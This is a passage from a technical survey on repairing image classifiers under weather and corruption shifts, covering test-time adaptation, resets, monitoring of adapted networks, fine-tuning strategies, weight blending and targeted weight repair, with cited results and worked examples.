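| 5 | 56.5% | 79.6% | 81.4% | 79.7% |

Averaged over all conditions, Tent gained 13.3 percentage points and re-estimating the statistics alone gained 12.2. More than nine tenths of the improvement came from replacing two stored numbers per channel, without any training. Guha Majumdar and Saha advise against ranking the methods because the methods' confidence intervals overlap. That seems too cautious for Tent, since the intervals mostly reflect differences between conditions, and all methods were tested under the same conditions. Tent was ahead at every severity, though never by more than 2 points.

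The gains depended heavily on the kind of corruption:

| Corruptions | Statistics only | Tent | EATA version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | +25.9 | +28.0 | +26.1 |
| Blur | +14.4 | +15.4 | +14.5 |
| Digital effects | +7.3 | +8.4 | +7.3 |
| Weather | +4.6 | +5.1 | +4.6 |

In the hardest condition, the strongest impulse noise, Tent raised accuracy from 27.1% to 67.0%. The gain in fog or snow is likely to be closer to that in the last row, because the unchanged network was already fairly accurate on this benchmark's simulated weather.

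Tent was less accurate than the unchanged network in six of the 75 conditions: brightness at severities 1 to 3, and fog, contrast change and out-of-focus blur at severity 1. The other two methods were each less accurate in those six and in fog at severity 2. All seven conditions are mild changes of appearance, and the unchanged network was at least 90% accurate in them. The largest loss was Tent's, at 1.1 points for brightness at severity 1.

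Such small losses can matter because mild conditions are common. Suppose a camera spends 95% of its time in slightly changed light, where Tent loses 1.1 points, and 5% in worse weather, where it gains 5. On average, Tent loses about 0.8 points. An engineer could avoid most of this loss by running Tent only when a monitor detects a serious change.

Guha Majumdar and Saha's results for EATA are weak evidence of how well the method works as its developers intended it. They tested what they call a "scoped reimplementation", and its results differ from those of re-estimated statistics by only 0.09 points on average. They suggest that filtering left few images to learn from. One filter's setting probably explains this. The filter discards an image if the cosine similarity between the network's shares for that image and a running average of earlier shares exceeds 0.05 (identical lists have a similarity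 of 1). With ten equally common categories, the running average soon approaches 10% for each. Even a completely confident answer then has a similarity of 1/√10, or 0.32, so the filter would discard almost every image after the first batch.

It also covers only one network and one benchmark of tiny images, so different mild conditions may cause harm with other networks or images.

### Networks without stored statistics

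Many newer networks use layer normalisation instead of batch normalisation. These include most vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and let information pass between all of them. Layer normalisation computes its mean and standard deviation within each image, so it has no stored statistics to correct. Tent can still train γ and β in these networks, but it can't make the correction that produced most of the gain on CIFAR-10-C.

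Mehrbod, Vianna and colleagues (2025), in *Test Time Adaptation Using Adaptive Quantile Recalibration*, offer a substitute that works with any normalisation layer and needs no gradients. Before delivery, a program runs 10,000 training images through the network and records 101 percentiles of each channel's values, from the lowest to the highest. In use, it computes the same percentiles for the current batch and maps each value to the corresponding place in the training distribution:

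new value = sⱼ + (x − tⱼ)/(tⱼ₊₁ − tⱼ) · (sⱼ₊₁ − sⱼ)

where x lies between the batch's percentiles tⱼ and tⱼ₊₁, and sⱼ and sⱼ₊₁ are the stored ones. If the batch's 30th and 31st percentiles are 1.7 and 1.8, and the stored ones are 4.0 and 4.2, a value of 1.75 becomes 4.1. Matching only the mean and deviation can shift and stretch a distribution, whereas this also corrects its shape.

The ends of the distribution are a problem because the highest value among 128 images is a poor estimate of the highest among 10,000. Mehrbod and colleagues therefore estimate the stored ends from many small samples, so that they are comparable with those of a small batch. When they cut off the extreme values instead, ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-C fell to between 3% and 4%.

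These are their results on ImageNet-C at severity 5, with batches of 128 images:

| Network | Unchanged | Tent | SAR | Quantiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, batch normalisation | 19.4% | 32.6% | 32.7% | 33.7% |
| ResNet-50, group normalisation | 32.6% | 32.6% | 32.6% | 36.2% |
| Vision transformer, extra pretraining | 40.6% | 34.1% | 34.1% | 45.6% |
| Vision transformer, ImageNet only | 24.6% | 24.6% | 24.6% | 29.0% |

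The comparison puts Tent and SAR at a disadvantage, because Mehrbod and colleagues reset both to the original weights after every batch. Both methods are meant to improve gradually over many batches, but here they got only one step. The reset doesn't affect the quantile method, which treats every batch separately. However, at severity 1, the quantile method lowered the accuracy of the network with group normalisation, which normalises groups of channels within one image, from 70.6% to 69.0%.

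Mehrbod and colleagues prove that quantile matching recovers the original values exactly in a simplified network, provided the environmental condition never changes the order of a channel's values. Real fog can reverse this order, as in the earlier example, where the dark coat at 100 m has a brightness of 0.87 and the light wall at 10 m only 0.68. A correction that treats every part of the picture alike can't undo this reversal.

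### Several conditions at once

Most experiments present one condition at a time, but a service that receives pictures from many cameras may get rain, darkness and blur in the same batch. Fan and colleagues found that mixing conditions makes adaptation harder, with one strong method reaching 71.3% on separate conditions but only 65.9% on a mixture. To find out why, they ran Tent separately on each of ImageNet-C's 15 corruptions and compared the resulting changes to the weights. The average cosine similarity between these changes was 0.69, but some pairs involving one particular corruption had a similarity close to zero. A single update for a mixed batch is therefore a compromise between the different directions in which each corruption would move the weights.

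Their method, MoETTA, gives each normalisation layer several sets of additional scales and shifts, called experts. A small added component, the router, picks one expert for each image, and the layer adds that expert's values to its original ones, which stay frozen. The same network can then process rainy and noisy images differently. The table shows accuracy on a mixture of all 15 corruptions at severity 5, in batches of 64. ConvNeXt is a modern convolutional network. Computing time was measured on a broader mixture and is relative to running the transformer unchanged.

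| Method | Vision transformer | ConvNeXt | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 55.5% | 54.8% | 1.0 |
| Tent | 63.2% | 58.9% | 2.3 |
| EATA | 64.3% | 64.5% | 2.4 |
| SAR | 60.8% | 61.7% | 4.4 |
| CoTTA | 60.5% | 59.7% | 8.0 |
| MoETTA | 67.2% | 67.4% | 2.5 |

Tent gained almost 8 points on a transformer here, although it lost more than 6 on one in the quantile study. The weights carried over from batch to batch this time, which probably explains much of the difference. EATA did better than Tent on both networks, so its filters can evidently help when they let enough images through. CoTTA takes a lot of computation because it updates all 86 million weights and runs extra copies of the network.

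The broader mixture adds drawings, other difficult photographs and ordinary ImageNet pictures. MoETTA led there too, with 66.2% accuracy on the transformer against 55.9% for the unchanged network. But it depends on a term in the loss that spreads the images over the experts. Without that term, accuracy on the mixture of corruptions fell to 26.3%, less than half the unchanged network's.

### Learning from something other than confidence

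Entropy is a poor guide when a network is confidently wrong. *When Test-Time Adaptation Meets Self-Supervised Models* (Han, Park and colleagues, 2025) shows this for networks that learned from unlabelled images and were taught categories only afterwards. At the same entropy, these networks had a higher loss than ordinarily trained ones, so making them more confident can strengthen wrong answers.

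Test-time training, which predates Tent, uses a different signal. Niu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence*, trace the idea to work by Sun and colleagues. The network has a shared first part and two separate ends. One end classifies the picture, and the other solves a task for which the program can make its own labels, such as telling by how much it has rotated the picture. In use, the program does this:

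1. It rotates the new image by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees.
2. It computes the loss of the rotation task, whose correct answer it knows.
3. It adjusts the shared part to reduce this loss.
4. It classifies the image with the adjusted network.

Learning to recognise rotation in fog may improve the features that the classifier also needs, but it may not help if the two tasks depend on different features. Rotation is also a poor choice of task for pictures taken straight down from a drone, which have no natural "up". The developers have to include the second task in the original training, so the method can't repair a network trained without it.

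*Position Aware Layer Queries for Test Time Training in Vision Language Models* (Modi, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) avoids that requirement for vision-language models. The method leaves the large model frozen and trains a small network, from random weights, on one test image to reproduce the large model's internal features at randomly chosen places and layers. The small network then supplies the features for the answer, and the program discards its weights before the next image. The idea is that a small network reproduces the regular part of the features more easily than the noise. The paper reports that this raised CLIP's accuracy by 9.8% on altered versions of ImageNet. Errors can't accumulate because nothing carries over between images, but the program has to train a network for every image.

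Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Adaptation by Causal Trimming*, address misleading features directly. A network that has learned to associate cows with grass may be confident and wrong about a dog on a meadow. Their program makes altered copies of the test image that should keep the object but vary incidental features. It finds the direction e along which the network's features z vary most between the copies, and removes that component:

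z' = z − (z · e)e

With z = (3, 4) and e = (0, 1), the result is (3, 0). The program does the same to each category's template and uses no gradients. Liu and colleagues report better results than earlier methods on five collections with real shifts. By their analysis, the method corrects a wrong answer only if the removed part caused the error and outweighed everything else. The method also depends on the copies varying in the relevant features. Copies with different colours may show that the network relies on colour, but not how it reacts to salt on the lens.

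### How adaptation fails

Small batches are the simplest problem. The mean of four independent values has a typical error of half a standard deviation, and the mean of 200 values has an error of about 7% of one. In the CIFAR-10-C study, reducing the batch from 512 images to 32 lowered the network's accuracy with re-estimated statistics from 83.6% to 82.3%, on six corruptions at severities 3 and 5. The study didn't test smaller batches, but a car's camera delivers one image at a time, and waiting for 32 would delay every answer. Consecutive frames are also similar, so 32 of them provide less information than 32 independent images.

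Larger batches don't always make Tent more accurate. Its accuracy in the same test was 83.8% with batches of 32 images, 85.1% with 128 and 84.8% with 512. Guha Majumdar and Saha suggest that accuracy may drop at 512 because Tent takes only 20 gradient steps over 10,000 images, compared with more than 300 with batches of 32.

Re-estimation does more harm when one category dominates the stream. Suppose a channel has an average value of 9 for vehicles and 1 for animals. In a balanced batch the mean is 5, so subtracting it makes vehicles positive and animals negative. On a motorway, every image shows vehicles, so the re-estimated mean is 9 and the output centres on zero. The output for a batch of only animals would also centre on zero, so re-estimation removes the information that distinguishes the two. Blending in the stored statistics limits the damage.

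Errors can also reinforce themselves. If fog makes the network mistake vans for cars, each confident mistake adjusts γ and β slightly, making the network more likely to call the next van a car. EATA's entropy filter doesn't stop this, because confident mistakes have low entropy and pass. Over a long run, the network can collapse, giving only one or a few answers whatever the image shows. Collapse can even give Tent's loss its lowest possible value, since a network that answers "car" with 100% confidence every time has an entropy of zero.

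Outsiders can also influence a network that adapts as it runs. In an online service, images from different users may share a batch, so one person's images affect the statistics that the network applies to everyone else's. Someone could submit images chosen to disturb those statistics, or to push the weights in a harmful direction over time. Keeping users' batches separate, limiting the size of each update and regularly restoring the original weights all reduce this risk.

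### Starting again from the original weights

Regular resets are hard to improve on. *RDumb* (2023) uses EATA without its penalty against forgetting and restores the original weights after a fixed number of steps. It outperformed the full EATA at every entropy-filter setting tested. At the most permissive setting, EATA's accuracy fell almost to chance, but the accuracy of the version with resets did not.

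Resets reduce performance only slightly because the network adapts quickly. Suppose a network steadily gains 10 points over 20 batches and resets every 1,000 batches. It loses an average of 5 points during 2% of the run, or 0.1 points overall, and no error can accumulate for more than 1,000 batches. *RDumb* also reports that the weights keep growing under entropy minimisation, which fits the earlier example of scores that become more decisive just by getting larger.

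*Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) criticises the fixed interval because accuracy drops noticeably right after each reset and one interval is unlikely to suit every case. Average accuracy hides this drop, which could come just as a car enters a fog bank. The paper also finds that several newer methods deteriorate over long runs, although their averaged teachers should in theory prevent this.

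*Persistent Test-time Adaptation in Recurring Testing Scenarios* (2023) reports that its method, PeTTA, had lower error on four benchmarks than periodic resets at every reset frequency tested. The comparison applied the resets to a different adaptation method, so the result doesn't directly contradict *RDumb*.

Others keep the resets but choose when to apply them. *RDumb++* (Mishra, 2026) resets the network when the entropy or the distribution of its predictions drifts, and reports accuracy 2 to 3 points above that of *RDumb* in nine runs of a million images each. *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (Lim, Hwang and Lee, 2026) also chooses which parts of the network to reset, because a full reset discards useful knowledge along with the errors. These improvements seem worthwhile, but an elaborate method still has to be compared with simply resetting the network,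 which is the main point of *RDumb*.

Test length matters for such comparisons. Guha Majumdar and Saha saw no collapse when they ran their three methods for 256 batches without a reset. Tent improved slightly, from 74.4% to 76.4%, when Gaussian noise returned after 160 batches of other corruptions. But at 200 images per batch, this stream would contain about 51,000 images, less than 1% of the 7.5 million in the long benchmark that Mishra describes. A camera running at ten frames a second produces 51,000 images in under an hour and a half.

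### Monitoring a network that changes

A monitor for a fixed network can use a fixed confidence threshold. Tent, however, raises the network's confidence over time whether or not its answers improve, so a low-confidence alarm with a fixed threshold would gradually stop going off. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, therefore recalibrate the threshold for each new version of the network, using a reserved set of 1,000 labelled images from ordinary conditions.

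Their monitor calls an answer uncertain if one minus the largest share exceeds the threshold. Apart from a small correction for chance, it then uses this bound:

error ≥ share of new answers that are uncertain − share of ordinary answers that are uncertain but right

Suppose the original network gets 10% of ordinary images wrong, and 4% of its answers on them are uncertain but right. If 30% of its answers in fog are uncertain, the bound implies that at least 26% of all its answers in fog are wrong. With a tolerance of 5 points, the limit is 15%, so the monitor raises an alarm. The statistics account for checking after every batch, so the probability of a false alarm over the whole run stays below a chosen level, which was 20% in the experiments.

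Any estimate made without labels needs an assumption. This guarantee assumes that the rate of uncertain but correct answers rises above its level on ordinary images by no more than the rate of confident mistakes. If fog lowers the network's confidence while its answers stay correct, the assumption fails and the monitor can raise a false alarm. With more confident mistakes, the bound still holds but lies further below the true error, so the alarm comes late or never.

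On ImageNet-C with gradually increasing noise, the bound was quite close to the one that Schirmer and colleagues computed with labels. In the strongest noise, the monitor raised an alarm within 25 steps for every adaptation method they tried, and it raised none on ordinary images. They also ran Tent with a very high learning rate until the network collapsed and put every image in the same category, which the monitor detected soon after. This probably works because a collapsed network also gets nearly all of the labelled images wrong. An engineer can use the same images for a simpler check, by regularly running the adapted network on them and restoring the original weights if accuracy falls. This would detect collapse and forgetting, but not errors that occur only in fog.

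Two features of the method limit its use in a car. It tracks the average error since the start, so a long period with few errors delays the alarm. If a network runs for 10,000 batches with 10% errors and then collapses to 90%, the average passes 15% only after another 667 batches. Restarting the monitor for every trip would shorten the delay, but each restart adds a new risk of a false alarm, of up to 20%. The mathematics also assumes that the images are independent, but consecutive video frames are not. Schirmer and colleagues acknowledge that the delay may be too long where a late alarm does far more harm than a false one.

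## How much can fine-tuning repair?

If a network misclassifies vans as cars in fog, fine-tuning it without labels can steadily increase its confidence in the wrong class. A few hundred labelled foggy photographs can correct the error, because the loss then depends on the right answer. Fine-tuning usually uses a small learning rate so that the network keeps most of what it has learned. How much accuracy it loses in other conditions depends partly on which weights the engineer allows to change and where the examples come from.

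### Which weights to change

Changing all the weights is the most flexible option, but a large network can memorise a few hundred examples. A common precaution is to train only the last layer and freeze the rest. For weather, it is often better to train the layers nearest the input.

Suppose a thin, even haze turns every pixel x into x' = t·x + A·(1 − t), which is the fog formula with the same t everywhere. The first layer can undo this exactly if its weights and biases change to

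W' = W/t and b' = b − W·A(1 − t)/t

because W'x' + b' then equals Wx + b, and all later layers receive the same numbers as in clear air. At t = 0.5, the weights double. The last layer has no such remedy. If haze has weakened the edges so much that an early channel outputs only zeros, no later weight can bring the signal back.

Real fog is harder to undo because t depends on distance, and a single set of first-layer weights can correct for only one distance. Doubling the weights also doubles the camera's noise.

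In *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022) prove a more general version for a two-layer network. If a condition multiplies the input by an invertible matrix M, changing the first-layer weights from W to WM⁻¹ restores the original answers. For some such conditions, no change to the last layer can do this. They then test real networks by changing one block of neighbouring layers at a time and freezing the others, which they call surgical fine-tuning.

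For CIFAR-10-C they used 1,000 labelled images for each of 14 corruptions, and for ImageNet-C 5,000 images for each of 15, or five per category. All were at the highest severity. The table shows average accuracy on other images with the same corruption:

| Weights changed | CIFAR-10-C | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 18.2% |
| All | 79.9% | 50.7% |
| Best single block | 82.8% | 51.6% |

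Fine-tuning the first block worked best for corruptions, but the choice of layers added only 2.9 and 0.9 points. At least nine tenths of the improvement came from fine-tuning itself. Some of that improvement may not need labels. Training a network with batch normalisation usually also updates its stored statistics, and in the CIFAR-10-C study of test-time adaptation, re-estimating those statistics alone gave 79.6% accuracy at the highest severity. Labels seem to help much more on ImageNet-C, where the best method without labels in the quantile study brought a ResNet-50 to 33.7%, well below the 50.7% reached by fine-tuning here.

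A second experiment by Lee and colleagues supports choosing which layers to train according to the fault. They added random noise to the weights of one block of a CIFAR-10 network. When the noise was in the first block, training that block brought accuracy to 92.5%, compared with 87.8% for training the whole network and 33.7% for training only the last layer. Training only the last layer works better when the labels change instead of the images. In an artificial test that reversed the numbering of the ten CIFAR-10 categories, it reached 93.8%, compared with 85.9% for training the whole network.

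The choice of which weights to update can matter even more without labels. Lee and colleagues updated a network on one ImageNet-C image after another, using a method that needs no labels. Updating all the weights reduced accuracy from 46.5% to 1.8%, while updating only the first block raised it from 46.5% to 49.0%.

For large pretrained networks, the advantage of choosing layers is less clear. The same study fine-tuned CLIP's vision transformer on 100 labelled tissue images from a new hospital, whose pictures differ in lighting among other things. It used two training algorithms, plain gradient descent (SGD) and AdamW, a variant of Adam:

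| Weights changed | SGD | AdamW |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.2% | 96.2% |
| All | 92.3% | 96.4% |
| Input layer | 95.6% | 96.9% |
| First three blocks | 92.5% | 95.0% |
| Last layer | 90.1% | 96.7% |

With AdamW, the network already did so well at the new hospital that there was little to repair. On satellite pictures from a new region, with one labelled image for each of 62 categories, training all the weights with AdamW reduced accuracy from 41.7% to 29.2%, while training only the last three blocks raised it to 46.1%. For a larger version of CLIP, training all the weights worked slightly better (52.9%) than training any subset. Neither test involves weather, and both networks are small by current standards, so the tests don't establish which layers to change in today's largest vision networks.

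Trying every block requires one training run for each, plus labelled images on which to compare the results. Lee and colleagues also tested a shortcut that needs a single run. It computes

size of the gradient / size of the weights

for each group of weights and gives groups with a high ratio a larger learning rate. This reached 81.4% on CIFAR-10-C and 51.2% on ImageNet-C, between full fine-tuning and the best block.

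### Small added modules

One can also leave every original weight alone and train a small addition. An adapter is a pair of narrow layers that adds a correction to the activations h:

h' = h + U·a(D·h)

Here D compresses h to a short list, a is an activation function, and U expands the result to the original length. A low-rank update instead corrects a weight table W:

W' = W + P·Q

If W has 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns, it contains 1,048,576 weights. If P is 1,024 by 8 and Q is 8 by 1,024, training adjusts only 16,384 numbers, 1.6% as many. P starts at zero, so the network initially behaves exactly like the original.

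A repair made with these modules is easy to undo, because removing them restores the original network exactly. A car can carry one module for fog and another for night.

The module's small size also limits what it can correct. Undoing the even haze described above requires multiplying all of W by 1/t. Adding P·Q to W can't do this exactly if P·Q has a rank of only 8 and W has a much higher rank. A change of scale in a normalisation layer can make the same correction with one number per channel. A low-rank update is therefore not necessarily the best small change for weather.

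REIN also trains small additions to a frozen network, and its results are encouraging for large networks. In the comparison by Shapiro and colleagues, including real bad-weather images in REIN's training data raised its scores in bad weather without lowering its score in clear weather. But the comparison was between two separately trained sets of additions, so it doesn't show what happens when someone adds a weather repair to a finished network.

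### How fine-tuning causes harm

When a developer attaches a new last layer to a pretrained network and trains everything together, the network can lose accuracy on images unlike the training examples. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, compared this with training only the last layer, and with training the last layer first and everything afterwards. The averages cover six familiar test sets and ten shifted ones:

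| Weights trained | Familiar images | Shifted images |
|---|---|---|
| All | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Last layer only | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Last layer, then all | 85.7% | 68.9% |

A tiny network with invented numbers shows the cause. It computes v·(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂), where b₁ and b₂ are pretrained features, both equal to 1, and v is the new last layer, which starts at 1. The correct output is 2x₁ + 2x₂, but x₂ is zero in every training example.

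If only v changes, it grows to 2 and the network's output is correct for every input. If all the weights change in small steps, v and b₁ grow together until their product is 2, at about 1.41 each. The examples don't affect b₂, so it stays at 1 and the network outputs 1.41x₂ instead of 2x₂. Kumar and colleagues call this feature distortion. Training the last layer first avoids it here, because once v is 2 there is no error left to change b₁.

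Stopping the training early doesn't solve the problem. Even when Kumar and colleagues used the shifted test images to choose the best stopping point and learning rate, full fine-tuning averaged 61.3%, while training only the last layer averaged 67.1%. Full fine-tuning did better, however, when the pretrained features were poor or when the shifted images closely resembled the familiar ones. The ten shifts were to drawings, other regions, other breeds of animal and new photo collections, and none involved weather.

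This evidence is less alarming for repairing a delivered network, because fog doesn't change the categories. The network therefore keeps its trained last layer, which avoids the mismatch that causes most of the distortion in the example. But fine-tuning can still do harm. Suppose the tiny network is correct, with v = 2 and b₁ = b₂ = 1, and fog introduces a new input x₃ whose feature b₃ starts at zero. Training all the parameters on examples that contain only x₃ gives v = 2.20 and b₃ = 0.91. The answer for x₃ is then right, but the answers for x₁ and x₂ are 10% too high.

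Freezing v prevents this, since b₃ then grows to 1 and nothing else changes. Lee and colleagues prove that there are cases like this in which first-layer training reaches zero error and full fine-tuning on a small dataset never does. They don't report accuracy on clean images after the repair, so their experiments don't show how much harm either method did in practice. Adding ordinary images to the training set also limits the harm, but only for the kinds of input those images cover.

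### Averaging the old and new weights

Some of the harm can also be reversed after fine-tuning. If θ_old are the original weights and θ_new the fine-tuned ones, the engineer can use a blend,

θ = (1 − α)·θ_old + α·θ_new

with α between 0 and 1. This costs no extra training, and the finished network is no slower than before. In *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues, 2021), the old network is CLIP as delivered and the new one is CLIP after fine-tuning on ImageNet. The second column is an average over five other collections, including sketches, artistic renditions and objects in unusual positions:

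| Weights | ImageNet | Five shifted collections |
|---|---|---|
| Old (α = 0) | 76.6% | 73.4% |
| Blend (α = 0.5) | 86.8% | 76.9% |
| New (α = 1) | 86.2% | 68.6% |

Fine-tuning raised accuracy by almost 10 points on ImageNet but lowered it by nearly 5 points elsewhere. The blend was more accurate than either network, both on ImageNet and elsewhere. Choosing randomly between the old and new networks for each image would have given only the average of their accuracies, 81.4% on ImageNet and 71.0% elsewhere.

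For a fog repair, the first column would be accuracy in fog and the second would be accuracy in clear weather and all other conditions. Wortsman and colleagues didn't test fog, so their figures don't show how much clear-weather accuracy a given α would preserve. An engineer can measure this with little effort by computing the blend for α = 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, testing each on labelled clear and foggy images, and choosing one with an acceptable loss in clear weather. The engineer then needs new images for the final score, because choosing the best of eleven blends makes its score on the first images slightly too high.

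Averaging works only if the two networks are closely related. Two networks that start from different random weights may detect the same edge in different channels, so averaging them mixes unrelated signals and usually leaves accuracy near chance. Averaging therefore can't combine Langford's original networks with the ones he retrained on Enki's contexts, because the retrained networks started from fresh weights. Even fine-tuning can move the weights too far. *Masked Images Are Counterfactual Samples for Robust Fine-tuning* (2023) found that α = 0.5 was no longer near the best choice for a network tuned by its own method, and suggests that the weights may have left the region where blends work well.

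Both networks also need a working last layer for the same categories. *Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2023) had to train this layer first for pretrained networks that lacked one, but a delivered network already has it. Blending has since spread beyond images. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) blends the weights from early and late stages of a language model's fine-tuning to keep its answers both varied and accurate.

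Accuracy on the fine-tuning task is a poor guide to how much fine-tuning harms a network's accuracy under other conditions. Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP with two learning rates that differed by a factor of ten. The two networks' accuracies differed by less than 0.3 percentage points on ImageNet but by up to 8 points on test sets with shifted distributions. An engineer who compares two repairs for fog only on foggy test images could easily choose the one that reduces accuracy more in other conditions.

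### Where the examples come from

The simplest source is a collection of failures from operation, labelled by hand. Training on failures alone is risky. If every collected failure is a van that the network called a car, the quickest way to reduce the loss is to stop answering "car". The set should also contain foggy images that the network already classified correctly, and ordinary images from the original training data if they are available. The loss is then a mixture,

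L = (1 − m)·L_ordinary + m·L_condition

where m is the share of training devoted to the condition. Langford altered about half of the images when he retrained from scratch, and the same mixture could serve for fine-tuning. A search such as Enki's can supply the contexts, but the repair will fit the simulated condition, which may differ from the real one.

Simulation provides a clean version of every damaged picture, so the early layers can also be trained directly to reconstruct it. *Enhance Visual Recognition under Adverse Conditions via Deep Networks* reports that two early layers trained this way gave better results when they weren't frozen afterwards. With half the pixels replaced by black or white, reconstruction followed by training of the whole network raised accuracy from 33.5% to 50.3%. For low-resolution pictures, it helped to train reconstruction on worse damage than the test contained.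 On test pictures shrunk by a factor of two, accuracy was 62.1% after reconstruction training with the same damage and 63.3% after reconstruction training with pictures shrunk by a factor of eight. The network had only four layers and learned from scratch, so these results suggest a way to repair trained networks but don't test it.

DeepRepair combines collected failures with the original training set when nobody has a formula for the condition. Yu, Qi and colleagues (2020), in *DeepRepair*, transfer the look of the failing pictures to ordinary ones:

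1. The program sorts the failing images into five groups of similar pictures.
2. It draws an image from a group as a style reference, with a higher probability for images near the group's centre.
3. A style-transfer program gives an ordinary training picture the colours and texture of the reference. A clear photograph of a dog may become a foggy one.
4. The program applies further changes, such as a rotation, and blends the result with the original picture.
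5. Training penalises wrong answers on the original picture and different answers on its altered versions.

The altered picture keeps its label. Identifying the failures requires knowing the right answers, but the style transfer uses only the failures' appearance, so unlabelled pictures of the condition might also work.

Yu and colleagues tested DeepRepair on three CIFAR-10 networks and 15 corruptions, with 1,000 failing images for each corruption. They report that it was more successful than two earlier repair methods for every network and corruption. On three kinds of blur, its relative improvement over one of them, SENSEI, was more than 500%, which could mean a rise from 5% to just over 30%. AugMix, the general method for distorting training images, came closer to DeepRepair's results. On the strongest of the three networks, AugMix did slightly better under several corruptions, including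 snow and motion blur, so using the style of the failures isn't always worth the extra effort.

These results count only images that the original network got wrong. In simulated fog, this network failed on 8,222 of 50,000 images, an accuracy of 83.6%. A repair that fixed half of these failures without causing new ones would raise accuracy to 91.8%. If it also made the network fail on 5% of the images it had classified correctly, accuracy would be 87.6%, but the share of repaired failures would be the same 50%. Yu and colleagues do report that accuracy on clean images improved slightly. The method also takes a lot of computation for a repair, since training could run for up to 500 passes through the data.

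### How many examples are enough?

The published repairs used between 62 and 5,000 labelled images for each new condition. The range partly reflects the number of categories, since 5,000 images for ImageNet are only five per category. On CIFAR-10-C, Lee and colleagues found that training only the early layers helped even with one image per category (ten in total). Its advantage over full fine-tuning shrank as the number of images grew, which is expected if the main danger is that the network memorises a small training set.

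Their theory suggests what the number depends on. In a simplified linear network, first-layer training finds a perfect repair with probability at least 1 − δ if the number of examples n satisfies

n > 10·d·ln(2/δ)

where d is the number of new directions that the condition adds to the inputs. With 20 new directions and δ = 0.05, about 740 examples are enough. The size of the network doesn't appear in the formula. Nobody knows d for real fog, so this can't replace an experiment, but it does suggest that a simple change such as dimming needs fewer examples than a varied one such as dirt on the lens.

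The stated numbers also leave out some of the labelled images needed. Lee and colleagues trained on 100 hospital images and used another 100 to choose the settings, and measuring the result takes more still. With 100 test images, an accuracy near 80% is uncertain by about 8 points either way, so an engineer couldn't reliably detect a difference as small as the 2.9 points between the best block and full fine-tuning on CIFAR-10-C. If only 300 labelled foggy photographs exist, it may be sensible to keep half for testing.

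### Does a repair for one condition help in another?

Early evidence was discouraging. *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (2018) trained networks from scratch on distorted photographs in 16 categories. A network trained on one distortion became better than people at recognising images with that distortion, but on other distortions it sometimes improved slightly and sometimes got worse.

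The most striking result came from two kinds of noise that people find quite similar. Uniform noise changes every pixel by a random amount, while salt-and-pepper noise turns some pixels black or white. A network trained on either was close to chance on the other. Training on eight distortions at once didn't help with the ninth either. When one kind of noise was left out, accuracy on it stayed between 11% and 14%, compared with more than 70% for a network trained on it and about 6% for guessing.

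In 2021 Eric Mintun, Alexander Kirillov and Saining Xie found that training on distorted images helps most with test corruptions that are similar in the features a network computes from them, which is not the same as looking similar to people. This fits the six families of corruptions that Laugros and colleagues found in the same year, since training on one corruption tends to help with others in the same family. A repair for one kind of blur may thus help with another kind but do little for a change of colour.

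The recent evidence for large pretrained networks is more indirect. In 2025, Fan and colleagues compared weight changes across ImageNet-C's corruptions and found that they were similar on average, though some pairs had almost nothing in common. A small weight change that suits one corruption should therefore usually help with another. These updates used no labels and changed only the normalisation layers, so fine-tuning with labels may behave differently.

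Two studies from 2026 found limits to training on simulated fog, even within that one condition. It didn't prepare Pouladi and colleagues' drone detector for dehazed images, and it gave detectors no advantage in real fog in the data efficiency study of synthetic fog. There is therefore little reason to assume that it will help in snow.

An engineer who expects several conditions should therefore include examples of each, or at least of each family. Training on them together is safer than repairing the network first for fog and later for darkness, because the second repair can undo part of the first. The network probably has enough capacity to learn them all, since in the 2018 experiments a single network of ordinary size reached high accuracy on all eight distortions it had trained on.

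## Can the faulty weights be found and edited directly?

The goal of direct weight repair is to locate the weights responsible for a set of failures and change only those, much as a programmer may need to change only a line or two to fix a bug. Fine-tuning usually changes thousands or millions of weights, even when an engineer restricts it to one block of layers.

### Arachne: locate, then search

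Programmers can locate a bug by comparing which lines of code run in failing and passing tests. As *FairFLRep* (2025) describes, a line is suspicious if many failing tests and few passing tests run it. This method can't be applied directly to a neural network, because a network uses nearly all its weights for every image. Repair methods therefore measure how strongly each weight affects the failures.

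Sohn, Kang and Yoo (2019), in *Arachne*, built a repair program that works like this:

1. It computes the gradient of the loss on the failing images for every weight in the last layer. It keeps the weights with the largest gradients, 20 for each failing image.
2. For each of these, it computes the forward impact, which is the weight multiplied by the activation it receives.
3. It keeps only weights that no other weight beats on both measures. If A scores 0.9 and 0.2, B 0.5 and 0.6, and C 0.4 and 0.5, then A and B stay, while C drops out because B beats it twice. About five weights usually remain.
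4. It creates 100 candidate sets of new values for these weights. In every round, each candidate moves towards the best values it has found so far and the best that any candidate has found, with some randomness. This is particle swarm optimisation.

Passing images matter only in the last step, where the program scores each candidate by

(fixed + 1)/(L_fail + 1) + (intact + 1)/(L_pass + 1)

"Fixed" is the number of failing images that the candidate corrects, and "intact" is how many of 200 passing images it still gets right. L_fail and L_pass are the losses on the two groups. Suppose one candidate fixes three of five failures with L_fail = 1 and keeps 199 passing images correct, while another fixes all five with L_fail = 0.5 but keeps only 196 correct. If L_pass is 0.1 for both, the first scores 183.8 and the second 183.1, so the candidate that breaks fewer passing images ranks higher.

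Choosing the weights carefully mattered. In 20% to 63% of runs, depending on the dataset, Arachne fixed a single failing image without breaking any of the 200 passing images. It never did so when the weights were chosen at random.

Sohn and colleagues also compared Arachne with what they call retraining, which is fine-tuning in the sense used here, on the same failing and passing images. The table shows the average effect on 10,000 test images when the repair targeted each network's most frequent confusion:

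| Target | Method | Newly right | Newly wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
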